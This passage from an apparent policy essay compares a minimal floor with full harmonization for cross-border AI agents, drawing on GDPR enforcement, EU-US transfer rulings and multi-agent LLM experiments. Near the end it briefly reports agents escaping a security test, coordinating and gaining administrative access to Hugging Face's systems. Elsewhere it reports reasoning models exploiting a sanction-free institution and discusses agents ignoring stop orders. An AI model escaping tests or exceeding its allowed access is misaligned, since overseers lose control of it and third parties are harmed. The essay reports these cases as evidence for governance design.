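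Several clauses let member states differ. States can choose the age, from 13 to 16, at which children may consent to online services without their parents. Belgium chose 13, France 15 and Germany 16. Member states can also write more specific rules on employees' data, add conditions for genetic, biometric and health data, and decide how to reconcile data protection with press freedom. Food allergies are health data, so an agent that records them for customers in several member states may still have to follow more than one set of rules.

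A company that operates in several member states deals mainly with one data protection authority, the one where it has its main European office. If a customer in Madrid complains about the travel agency, the Berlin authority leads the investigation and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the Berlin authority rejects their objections, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, where all the national authorities sit. The Board can impose a decision by a two-thirds vote, or by a simple majority if it misses its deadline.

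This procedure guards against lenient home authorities, which make mutual recognition risky, and it has changed results. The Irish authority first proposed to fine WhatsApp €30–50 million for telling users too little about how it used their data. Eight other authorities objected, the Board intervened, and the final fine in 2021 was €225 million. In 2023 the Irish authority wanted to stop Meta's transfers of Facebook data to the US without fining the company. The Board insisted on a fine, which came to €1.2 billion.

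Enforcement has still been uneven. The law firm DLA Piper counted €5.88 billion in fines across Europe from May 2018 to January 2025, of which the Irish authority had imposed €3.5 billion, or about 60%. Ireland's share is probably due more to Meta, TikTok and other large firms having their European offices there than to Irish severity. The privacy group noyb calculated from the authorities' figures for 2018–2023 that 1.3% of cases ended in a fine, with national shares ranging from 0.03% in the Netherlands to almost 7% in Slovakia. These shares may exaggerate the real differences, because authorities may count cases differently and can correct a company without fining it, but a gap that wide is hard to explain by counting alone.

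In late 2025, more than seven years after the common code took effect, the EU adopted another regulation on how to apply it. The regulation sets deadlines of 12 to 15 months for most cross-border investigations from April 2027.

### How data may leave

The GDPR has exceptions for transfers that are necessary. One example in noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* is booking a hotel, so the travel agency may send a guest's name to Chile. Running the agent on an American model is a choice, not a necessity, and needs another legal basis. An adequacy decision is the simplest one, and it works as follows:

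1. The Commission examines the other country's law and practice, including government access to data, people's legal remedies and whether an independent authority enforces the rules.
2. It asks whether the protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The foreign rules may use different means, but they have to work about as well in practice.
3. The European Data Protection Board gives an opinion, which does not bind the Commission, and representatives of the member states vote.
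4. The Commission adopts the decision, and companies may then send data to that country without further authorization.
5. The Commission monitors the country and reviews the decision at least every four years. It can suspend, amend or repeal it.
6. People who think their data is at risk can complain to a national authority or court. A national court can refer the question to the Court of Justice, since only the EU's own courts can strike the decision down.

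The EU has recognized data protection in more than a dozen countries and territories as adequate, and some of them adjusted their rules to qualify. Japan adopted supplementary rules that apply only to data from Europe, so a Japanese company may have to protect a German customer's record more strictly than a Japanese customer's. This works much like a gateway, because Japan changed how it treats incoming European data without changing the rest of its law.

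### Two decisions struck down

The first American arrangement, Safe Harbour, let companies promise to follow a list of privacy principles, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) punished those that broke the promise. In 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks about US surveillance, an Austrian law student named Max Schrems complained to the Irish data protection authority about Facebook sending his data to America. The authority declined to investigate because the European Commission had already found Safe Harbour's protection adequate.

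In October 2015 the Court of Justice ruled that national authorities must examine such complaints, and it struck down Safe Harbour. The Commission had never established that American law limited the government's access to the data, and Europeans had no way to challenge that access in court. The "essentially equivalent" test comes from this judgment.

Its successor, Privacy Shield, added an ombudsperson in the US State Department to handle complaints about surveillance. The Court struck down Privacy Shield too in July 2020, finding that American surveillance programs went beyond what was strictly necessary and that the ombudsperson was not independent and could not bind the intelligence agencies. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) summarizes both defeats as failures on privacy and redress.

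| Arrangement | Adequacy decision in force | Gap before the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbour | July 2000 to October 2015 | 9 months |
| Privacy Shield | July 2016 to July 2020 | 3 years |
| Data Privacy Framework | Since July 2023 | |

More than 4,000 companies had relied on Safe Harbour and more than 5,000 on Privacy Shield. After the judgment against Safe Harbour, European authorities gave companies until the end of January 2016 to find another legal basis. Hamburg's data protection authority later fined Adobe, Punica and Unilever between €8,000 and €11,000 each for switching too late. Companies had no grace period after the judgment against Privacy Shield.

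Most switched to standard contractual clauses, a contract text approved by the Commission in which the recipient promises European-level protection. The Court had upheld these clauses in 2020 on the condition that a company sending data checks whether the destination's law allows the recipient to keep its promises, and adds safeguards or stops the transfer if it does not. Even a small travel agency sending data to the United States therefore had to assess American surveillance law, which the Commission had just misjudged for the second time. Meta's €1.2 billion fine was for transfers under these clauses.

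### The third arrangement

The Data Privacy Framework of 2023 rests on an executive order by President Biden that limits surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate. The order also provides for a Data Protection Review Court, a body within the US Justice Department that can order intelligence agencies to correct violations. More than 3,700 organizations had joined the framework by November 2026, according to *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026).

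Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The court dismissed his entire case on September 3, 2025. It held that the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges protect their independence. It also held that American agencies may collect data in bulk without prior approval, as long as judges can review the collection afterward.

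Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on October 31. Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) lists four grounds:

- The rules on appointing and dismissing the judges do not make them independent.
- A court that the executive branch set up is not a tribunal "established by law".
- Bulk collection needs approval beforehand.
- The president can secretly update the list of purposes for which agencies may collect data in bulk.

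The appeal was still pending in November 2026. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, described the framework as "politically fragile" and untested at the Court of Justice, which struck down both earlier arrangements it examined.

The framework faced a different threat on June 29, 2026, when the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners without cause. The FTC enforces companies' promises under the framework, and by noyb's count the European Commission's adequacy decision refers to the FTC 259 times. In *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, a letter to the European Commission, European Data Protection Board chair Talus (2026) noted that the adequacy decision explicitly mentions the commissioners' protection from dismissal and asked for a close assessment.

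Officials on both sides are calm about the ruling. Duball reports that Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the US Department of Commerce, sees no practical effect because the FTC can still enforce companies' commitments. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said that the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. Greenstein's answer is not fully convincing because it shows only that the FTC can act, and the independence requirement is about whether it would act against the president's wishes. Few complaints reach the FTC, though. They go first to the company, then to an independent complaints body and, if necessary, to arbitration. BBB National Programs' *Data Privacy Framework Services Procedure Report 2025-2026* (2026) shows that one such body, with 709 participating companies, received 49 complaints from the EU, the UK and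 Switzerland in a year and found one potentially eligible.

Lawyers also disagree about the review court. Propp, Swire and a co-author argue in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress* that it survives. The Supreme Court ruled on a limit that Congress had placed on the president, while the review court's independence comes from limits that a president placed on the executive branch by executive order. noyb considers that the weakness, since President Trump could change the order at any moment. Trump has also dismissed members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which is supposed to check how the redress system works. James (2026) discusses the lawsuit over two of those dismissals in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*.

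Latombe's appeal may not settle any of this, because in an action for annulment EU courts judge a decision by the facts at the time it was adopted, and this one was adopted three years before *Slaughter*. Schrems was preparing a new challenge based on that ruling but had not filed it by mid-November. The Commission's next evaluation is due in 2027, according to Euronews (2025).

### A lower standard that more countries can share

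The Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) system is closer to an interoperability floor. It grew out of a scheme that the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) set up in 2011. Its members share a list of 50 requirements, and approved private or public bodies certify companies that meet them. A certified company must also obey any stricter law in the countries where it operates.

Global CBPR Forum's *Members & Associates* lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the Dubai International Financial Centre, Japan, South Korea, Mexico, the Philippines, Singapore, Taiwan and the United States. The UK, Bermuda, Mauritius and Nigeria are associates. But only companies headquartered in Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Taiwan or the US can be certified, according to Global CBPR Forum's *Privacy Certifications*. The hotel in Chile therefore could not be certified, however well it protected its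 guests' data.

The GDPR has its own certification for companies that receive European data, although nobody had approved a scheme for it by the first half of 2024. G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Comparative analysis of core elements of GDPR certification* (2024) sets out how the two differ:

| Question | GDPR certification | Global CBPR |
|---|---|---|
| Where can people complain? | To a European authority, or a court where they live | To the company or its certifier. Access to a court depends on local law |
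| What if a foreign government demands data? | The company must tell the exporter and challenge the demand if necessary | The company needs a procedure, but the system does not prescribe the response |
| How long may a company keep data? | No longer than the purpose requires | No limit |
| Must it report a data breach? | Yes, to authorities and the people affected | Not under the 2024 rules |
| May software decide alone? | Only with safeguards, such as a right to human intervention | No rule |

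The two regimes could agree on security and transparency, but they have little in common on the matters that brought down Safe Harbour and Privacy Shield. The gap will narrow slightly from April 2027, when the CBPR list grows to 57 requirements, with new ones on breach notification, risk assessment and children's data, according to the Global CBPR Forum's *Global Forum Assembly (GFA) Chair Annual Report* (2026). A floor can therefore rise over time, although this one took about 15 years.

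Few companies have joined. The same report gives about 100 certified companies in June 2025, covering more than 2,000 entities, and 30% growth over the next nine months. That makes about 130 companies, compared with more than 3,700 participants in the Data Privacy Framework, though the two may count corporate groups differently. The framework most likely attracts more companies because joining it makes transfers from the whole EU lawful, whereas the report names only Japan, Singapore, Dubai's financial center and Bermuda as recognizing the CBPR certificate as a basis for transfers. The framework also lets companies certify themselves, which is cheaper than an outside review.

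The enforcement record is thin. In 2016 the FTC sent warnings to 28 companies that appeared to claim APEC certification falsely, as Hunton Andrews Kurth's *FTC announces warning letters to companies falsely claiming APEC CBPR certification* reports. The next year it settled with Sentinel Labs, SpyChatter and Vir2us, which had advertised a certification they never held, and barred them from making such claims again (FTC, 2017). These cases protect the certification from false claims, but none tested whether certified companies follow the rules.

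TRUSTe (2023), which certifies American companies, received 239 complaints in a year about the 65 companies it had certified under the APEC scheme. It closed 85 on procedural grounds, such as an invalid email address, and 71 because they were outside its remit. It recorded that a company had removed personal data, closed an account or validated someone's credentials in only two cases. More than half of all complaints came from people who could not reach a company or could not exercise a choice or right over their data, so the low number may mean the process is hard to use rather than that companies behave well.

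TRUSTe also earns its income from the companies it certifies. In 2014 it settled FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 annual rechecks under its own privacy seals while telling the public that it rechecked every company each year. If private bodies approved AI agents, someone would need to audit those bodies. In TRUSTe's case, that role fell to a national regulator with power over a domestic firm.

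### What the GDPR did to new products

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known estimate of how much the GDPR reduced innovation. It follows 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and developers launched about half as many new ones in the following quarters. Using a model of what users want and when developers enter the market, the paper estimates that in the long run the GDPR reduces both app use and the benefit consumers get from apps beyond what they pay by about a third.

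The fall in new apps matters more than the exits if nobody can tell in advance which apps will succeed. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that the number of new apps fell by 47% and the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, so developers did not abandon only their weakest ideas. It also reports that the remaining apps became less intrusive, a benefit that the estimate of consumers' losses leaves out.

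Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, objected that the paper had no control group and lacked a key variable, and so probably overestimated the exits. The objection is serious because Google also changed its own rules during 2018, for example by requiring new apps to support a recent version of Android, and a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of those changes from the GDPR's. MediaPost's *GDPR Has A Chilling Effect On App Development, Paper States* gives the paper's counts as 2.1 million apps in July 2016 and 2.8 million in late 2017, followed by a fall of about 32%, to roughly 1.9 million, by the end of 2018. That is only about 10% below the 2016 level, so some of the exits may reflect the end of an unusual boom. Neither point fully accounts for the fall in new apps, though Google's changes could have contributed to it.

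Other economists have used control groups, and their results are smaller but point in the same direction:

- Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, found about a quarter fewer monthly deals in the EU relative to the US. If some investors simply moved their money from Europe to America, though, the comparison counts each such deal twice.
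- Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 websites. A week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors, and the market for those suppliers had become 17% more concentrated. The number of suppliers had largely recovered by the end of the year.
- Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used records from a large cloud company. Two years on, European firms stored 26% less data than comparable American ones and did 15% less processing. The paper estimates that the GDPR raised the cost of data by about 20% on average.

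Storing less data was one of the law's aims, so the last result is partly a sign that it worked.

All of these studies compare strict rules with looser ones, not one code with 27 national ones, which limits what they can show about the choice between a floor and a full code. A strict rule would probably have cost app developers something even if every member state had written its own, and the total might have been higher. When the Commission proposed the GDPR in 2012, it forecast that replacing the national laws would save companies about €2.3 billion a year. Uniformity clearly extended the cost to every member state at once and left none of them free to try a lighter rule for small developers, which might have shown how much of the cost was avoidable.

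### An agent in the middle of a task

The American and European courts that shaped these arrangements are bound by different constitutions. The Court of Justice can end recognition, but it cannot order the United States to protect FTC commissioners from dismissal. The US Supreme Court had no duty to consider how its ruling would affect European data. When Germany refused a French liqueur, the Court of Justice could bind both countries, but no court can bind both the EU and the United States. Either side can therefore end the arrangement on its own, but restoring it requires both.

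For about 45 of the 134 months since October 2015, the EU has had no adequacy decision for the US. Data kept flowing mainly because companies could fall back on contracts. Recognition of foreign agents would need a similar fallback, but one that takes effect faster. A company's lawyers can spend months replacing one legal basis with another, while the travel agency's agent may call its American model hundreds of times on the morning of a judgment. Its developer would have to decide in advance what the agent should do after a judgment, such as switch to a European model or remove names before each call.

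A recognition decision could also list the facts it depends on and the consequences if one changes. The Commission's decision relied on the protection of FTC commissioners, yet almost five months after that protection disappeared, the Commission's assessment was still "ongoing". For agents, software could continuously check some of the facts behind a decision, such as whether a foreign register still answers queries or how quickly it publishes revocations. Software cannot check whether a regulator is free to act against its own government, so a person would still have to judge that, ideally by a deadline.

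Under European certification, a foreign company that receives data must agree by contract that the people whose data it receives can sue it in Europe. This requires no common court. Germany could similarly require a Chilean agent's operator to agree to answer claims in German courts before admitting the agent. As with A-corps, this would help claimants little unless the operator had assets or insurance to pay them.

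Review after the event suits AI agents less well than it suits bulk data collection, for which the General Court accepted it. A later order can at least require an intelligence agency to delete data it should not have. But a payment to a fraudulent hotel may be unrecoverable within minutes, and a judge cannot retrieve a passport number from everyone who has copied it. Checks on payments and sensitive data would have to come before the agent acts.

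Recognition can also end halfway through a booking. If the travel agency's agent has paid the deposit but not yet sent the guest's passport number, the guest may lose the room if the agent stops immediately, but sending the number may break the law. Neither Schrems case involved software in that position. A floor for agents could include a rule for unfinished tasks, such as letting an agent complete what it has already paid for but not start anything new.

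## Experiments with groups of AI agents under shared and differing norms

The cases so far concern rules that people wrote for companies and software. Researchers have also had groups of language-model agents play simple games to see which norms they adopt, what overturns those norms, and what happens when agents with different norms meet. The games leave out courts, contracts and customers, but they are the main controlled evidence on how robust minimal floors or full harmonization might be.

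### Conventions that nobody wrote

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a naming game played by 24 copies of one model. At each step, two agents chosen at random each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five encounters and was not told that it belonged to a group.

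With three of the four models tested, the whole group was using one letter within about 15 rounds, while the fourth and least advanced model took longer. Groups of 200 agreed about as quickly. Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when single agents showed no preference at the start. In games with only two letters, a preference appeared by an agent's third encounter and then spread through the group. A conformity assessment that tests one agent at a time would not detect this bias.

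The researchers then added "committed" agents, which always used a different letter. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had adopted. One model's groups abandoned the less favored letter without outside pressure. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) repeated the test with more models. In one run, 6 committed agents in a group of 24 got the other 18 to switch within 162 interactions. With two of the models, groups switched when 20% of the agents were committed. Five models needed 30% or more, and two never switched.

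An unwritten norm against bluffing might therefore last among agents built on one model and collapse among agents built on another. One developer could also create a committed minority in minutes, since 2% of a market of 10,000 agents is 200. This is an argument for including proof of identity in an interoperability floor, because sellers could then see that the 200 agents have one principal.

The agreement in these games may depend less on interaction than it appears to. In the 2026 benchmark, five models with full records matched in all of their first twenty interactions, always on the same name, because the copies shared a habit and had nothing to negotiate. Critics of the original experiment also suspected that the models had seen the game in their training data. Ashery's group replied in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that they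 aimed to study how groups behave in a standard setting, where pairs that agree locally on different names still end up with one.

Full agreement is also less common when agents deal only with their neighbors in a network. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), the typical group had narrowed to three or fewer conventions after about 200 rounds, but only a minority of groups settled on one. The hotel's agent will probably deal repeatedly with some sellers and never with most others, so several local conventions could survive.

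### When agents with different conventions meet

All those groups consisted of copies of one model. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) mixed eight agents each of a large, a medium and a small model from the same family. Each model started with its own meaningless label in memory, and the agents got no reward for agreeing. The study ran 108 trials for each of seven families, and the strongest model's label won most often in all seven. In games with two labels, the larger model's label won 67–83% of the time. When three models of similar size came from different families, their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the trials, close to chance.

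Minegishi and colleagues propose that larger models more consistently repeat whichever label they have recently heard most often, so other agents' labels change their behavior less. The winning label was arbitrary. If this carries over to trade, a country whose agents run on the strongest model could spread its conventions abroad without passing a law. But an agent would presumably hold more firmly to a developer's instruction, such as keeping logs for 24 months, than to an arbitrary label.

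Agents seem to settle conventions less easily with people than with each other. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), pairs of people and pairs of AIs both developed shared ways of describing things, but mixed pairs consistently failed to, even when the model was prompted to behave more like a human. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varied the share of agents in larger groups. A few agents helped the humans agree on their own expressions, a moderate share disrupted agreement, and a high share restored it around the agents' expressions. Unwritten norms may therefore be least reliable while people and agents both do much of the buying and selling, which is a reason to write the important ones down.

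### Sharing a resource and choosing a regime

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes experiments in which agents had something to lose. Altruistic, selfish and mixed groups drew on a common resource, punished one another and voted on a norm. Among simple rule-based agents, mixed groups typically did best when the resource regrew quickly, because their variety gave them more behaviors and norms to select from. When it regrew slowly, altruistic groups lasted longer. Among language-model agents, the effect of the starting norms depended on the model. These results give some support to the idea that local variety helps people discover better rules, at least while groups can recover from mistakes.

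*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) let five agents write and vote on the rules for a shared fishery. When fish were plentiful, the share of communities in which everyone survived was 22.5 percentage points higher with self-government. When there were too few fish to feed all five, the advantage disappeared. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents with equal power kept a shared pool of $120 nearly full over 12 rounds, while groups with unequal power exhausted theirs earlier and more often.

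*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) comes closest to testing how agents choose between regimes. In each round of a game about contributing to a common fund, agents joined either an institution with sanctions or one without. A sanction let a member spend one token to take three from another. According to the summary in *PAVE* (2026), models trained to reason at length systematically chose the institution without sanctions and exploited it, while GPT-4o agents chose the one with sanctions and cooperated. The risk that developers will shop for the easiest approval may therefore extend to agents. A floor that sets norms but leaves enforcement to each regime would not prevent this, since agents could choose a regime that enforces nothing.

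Agents given identical rules can still behave differently. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes a game in which twelve copies of a model decided how much to give one another over twelve rounds. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and declined among GPT-4o agents. A uniform code would remove differences between countries' rules but not these differences between models.

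### A mediator between clashing norms

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested mediation among three agents that had to plan a cultural festival. The first represented an East Asian community and wanted a large performance at midday. The second represented a South Asian religious community and demanded silence at midday and bare feet in sacred areas. The third represented a Western community and insisted on shoes for safety. After each of ten rounds, a fourth agent summarized the positions and scored the agreement from 0 to 10, with 8 as the threshold for success.

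When the fourth agent only summarized, one of the three runs sometimes passed the threshold and the other two stayed near 5. When it was also instructed to suggest compromises, all three runs improved by the second or third round and then settled mostly between 9 and 10. One kind of compromise treated special flooring and a controlled perimeter as being as safe as shoes. This is a small-scale equivalence decision, because the third agent keeps its goal but accepts a different rule for reaching it.

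The result is encouraging but weak. Each condition had only three runs, and the agent that proposed the compromises also graded them. The agents could also drop a "sacred" demand without consequences, which a real community or regulator could not do.

*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) provides better evidence, from an experiment with people. Pairs first reached a deal themselves, and then an AI interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a new one. Most pairs accepted the new deal, and they reported more satisfaction than people who had negotiated without help. The mediators in both experiments worked by getting the parties to change their positions. Neither experiment tests whether a gateway can connect two rules without changing them.

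### How pointless rules can help enforcement

An older line of research suggests that a group can have too few rules. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) distinguishes important rules, which protect someone, from "silly rules", such as dress codes, which harm nobody directly when broken. In the paper's simulation, a potential rule-breaker meets a victim and a bystander, and obeys only if the bystander is the kind who punishes. Bystanders who punish signal this at a small loss to themselves. Members gain 1 point when an important rule protects them and lose 1 when it doesn't, so they benefit from staying in the group only if more than half the members punish.

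Nobody knows the true share. A member who starts with the equivalent of $\alpha$ observations of punishers and $\beta$ of non-punishers, counting later encounters too, estimates it as

$$p = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

In a settled group, $\alpha = 30$ and $\beta = 20$, so members estimate the share of punishers at $p = 0.6$. After a scare, they have the same estimate but much less confidence in it, with $\alpha = 1.2$ and $\beta = 0.8$. Two encounters with non-punishers then lower the estimate to $1.2/4 = 0.3$, and leaving the group looks sensible. In the settled group, the same two encounters lower it only to 0.58. Silly rules help because they give members more encounters to learn from. If nine dealings in ten fall under a silly rule, a member sees about ten bystanders for every important dealing and soon has a good estimate again.

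The simulation had 1,000 groups of 100 members, 60% of whom actually punished rule-breakers. After a scare, about three-quarters of the groups with many silly rules survived for 250 time steps, with 50 members left on average. Groups with few silly rules lost most of their members even if they survived. When only 40% punished, so that members were better off leaving, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. Silly rules helped only when they were a light burden. In settled groups where the burden was heavier, members learned nothing new from silly rules, and the rules made the group more likely to collapse.

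In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2022), groups of eight agents learned by trial and error to collect berries, one kind of which was poisonous after a long delay. The agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry without a taboo. The taboo made any agent that ate the berry change color, and others earned points for punishing that agent. Adding a second taboo on a harmless berry reduced poisoning throughout training and made groups less likely to relapse into punishing innocent agents. However, it raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training, and the game supplied the rules and rewarded agents for enforcing them.

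Later research examines how newcomers learn a group's norms. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents that assumed shared norms existed could infer them from others' behavior, and converged on some even when there were none at first. *Normative Modules* (2024) gave agents a component to identify which of several rule-giving institutions a group obeys. *Reading the Room* (2026) used 48 silly norms, such as writing more than 400 words, to test whether language models can learn community rules they could not have memorized in training.

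In *NormGym* (2026), language-model agents learned an unfamiliar norm only from their own violations, not from watching others comply with it or break it, and training barely helped. The earlier simulated groups recovered from a scare by watching others, so current agents may gain little from extra rules in that way. The berry experiment applies somewhat better to current agents, since its agents could learn from being punished themselves.

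The argument still counts against the thinnest possible floor. Suppose the only worldwide norm were to obey stop orders. Most agents would never receive one, so neither they nor their principals would find out whether foreign platforms enforce anything. An easy norm that applies to every dealing, such as disclosing that one is an AI, gives everyone frequent evidence of enforcement. Local rules can't provide this evidence, because a platform that enforces a German logging rule may not enforce the floor. The evidence is useful only if platforms that check disclosure also act on stop orders. The simulation assumes something like this, since its punishers enforce every rule. The argument doesn't favor a full code, which would add many burdensome rules to the easy ones.

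### Ten agents that fail together

The opposite danger is that agents are too similar. If ten agents each have a 1% chance of ignoring a stop order on a given day and fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is $1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%$, and the chance that all ten fail is $0.01^{10} = 10^{-20}$. If they share one fault, both chances are 1%. In the middle column below, about half of each agent's risk comes from a shared component and the rest is independent.

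| | Independent | Half shared | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures per day | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| At least one agent fails | 9.6% | 5.4% | 1% |
| All ten fail | $10^{-20}$ | 0.5% | 1% |

Sameness among the agents does not raise the average number of failures, and it makes days without any failure more common. If ten failures do ten times the harm of one, sameness doesn't change the average harm either. It matters when a supplier could survive one absurd order but not ten, or when the other agents are supposed to take over from one that fails. Making half of the risk independent only halves the chance of a total failure, which is still far higher than in the first column.

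Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one set with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar between models from the same company or with the same architecture. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so shared errors may become more common as models improve.

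Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had chosen at random, $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3% of applicants, would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly selected language model, about 20% received none. Some of this overlap in rejections reflects legitimate agreement about who is qualified. But if several models misjudge a small towel supplier in the same way, it could similarly lose most of its customers at once.

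Newer figures point the same way:

- *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models was worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item.
- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters, it is typically 0.1–0.3.
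- Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same problem 5.2% of the time, over twice what the correlations between pairs predicted. Only 17 problems lie behind this figure, so it is uncertain, but the paper also proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often everyone fails.

The first result follows from a standard formula, given in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), for how many independent votes $N$ correlated ones are worth:

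$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

At the measured average correlation of $\rho = 0.39$, nine judges count as about 2.2 independent votes, and even an unlimited number would count as only $1/0.39 \approx 2.6$.

### Shared rules and shared software

These results are about shared or similar models, not shared rules. If every country requires 12 months of logs, ten developers can still write ten different logging programs, and a bug in one need not affect the others. Ten agents that use the same program will have the same bug even if their countries' rules differ. A flaw in a shared rule, such as an easily forged stop-order format, can still affect everyone.

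Full harmonization therefore need not produce identical faults, but it may still encourage them, because expensive certification favors a few large suppliers and developers can save money by copying one approved program. A floor doesn't guarantee variety either, since Germany and Chile could have quite different laws while most agents in both countries run on the same model.

Different models can make the same mistakes about a country's laws. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Asking several models to check an agent against a foreign country's law could therefore be less accurate than asking the best one.

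It is probably better to enforce the most important norms outside the model where possible. Ordinary code can check the signature on a stop order, and separate teams can write that code independently. Deciding whether a sentence is a bluff requires judgment, so agents will rely on language models for it and are more likely to fail together. This is another reason for a floor to favor norms that simple software can enforce.

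### What a laboratory group leaves out

Laboratory agents have no owners who can be sued, and usually no developer who corrects them after a complaint. They meet at random, remember little and often choose between options with no real consequences. *In Search of Machine Normativity* adds that experimenters describe the stakes in the instructions, for example by calling an outcome a punishment, so the resulting norms may reflect the wording and the model's training. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) points out that agents in a group can behave alike whether or not they share expectations about how members should act. Groups with and without shared expectations look the same until circumstances change, and that is when robustness matters.

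The experiments are most informative about mechanisms that do not depend on law, such as copies of a model sharing a habit, and much less informative about thresholds. They do not show that 25% of agents could overturn a disclosure rule that a regulator enforces with fines. Laws may also fail to prevent agents from coordinating in unexpected ways. Minegishi and colleagues mention a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test, coordinated with one another and gained administrative access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

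None of these experiments compares the two designs, and apparently no other published one does. A direct test would have the same agents make the same cross-border purchases twice, once under a short floor with differing local rules and a gateway, and once under a single full code. Researchers would introduce a faulty agent, a cheat, a forged stop order and a situation that neither set of rules covers, and measure how far the damage spreads, how long recovery takes and how many honest deals fail. They would have to test each design both with agents that all run on one model and with agents that run on several, or they could mistake the effect of a shared model for the effect of shared rules.

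Such a test would need many more runs than the three per condition in the mediation experiment. If all agents fail together in 0.5% of runs, as in the middle column of the table, researchers would need about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once.

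## Who may decide: the legitimacy of each design

An experiment could show which design limits damage better, but not who has the right to impose it on people in other countries. Doing nothing doesn't avoid the problem, because developers and platforms then set the rules by default. *Governance by Design* compared OpenClaw, an open ecosystem where people's agents find and use each other's published skills, with a list of 64 functions that a working society is supposed to need. OpenClaw had at most 19% of them, and the institutions for setting common goals and preserving shared values were among the weakest. (The list comes from one sociological theory, so the percentage is rough.)

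### The burden of proof on a central rule

Subsidiarity is the principle that a higher authority should act only where lower ones can't achieve the aim well enough. The EU's treaty applies it wherever the Union shares power with its members. For the hotel's agent, a common format for stop orders passes this test easily, since no country acting alone can make foreign systems recognize its orders. A common period for keeping logs mostly fails, because Germany can set its own for agents that deal with German sellers.

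Someone still has to judge whether a rule passes. In the EU, national parliaments have eight weeks to object to a draft law on this ground. If the objections reach a third of the available votes, the European Commission usually has to review the draft but may keep it. Parliaments reached that threshold in 2012, 2013 and 2016, and the Commission withdrew only the first proposal. If a worldwide floor had a similar procedure, parliaments would probably need a stronger power to keep the list short.

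The case for putting the burden of proof on the center rests on lasting disagreement. In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) criticize much AI safety work for assuming that people would agree on values if they had enough time, information and reasoning ability. They argue that many disagreements would persist even then. For example, some societies think fairness means equal shares, while others want shares to follow need, effort or rank. Leibo and colleagues think societies hold together through courts, legislatures and habits of compromise, and don't need shared values. They recommend that AI systems adapt to their context, that communities be able to customize them, that the rules keep changing, and that authority be divided among several centers.

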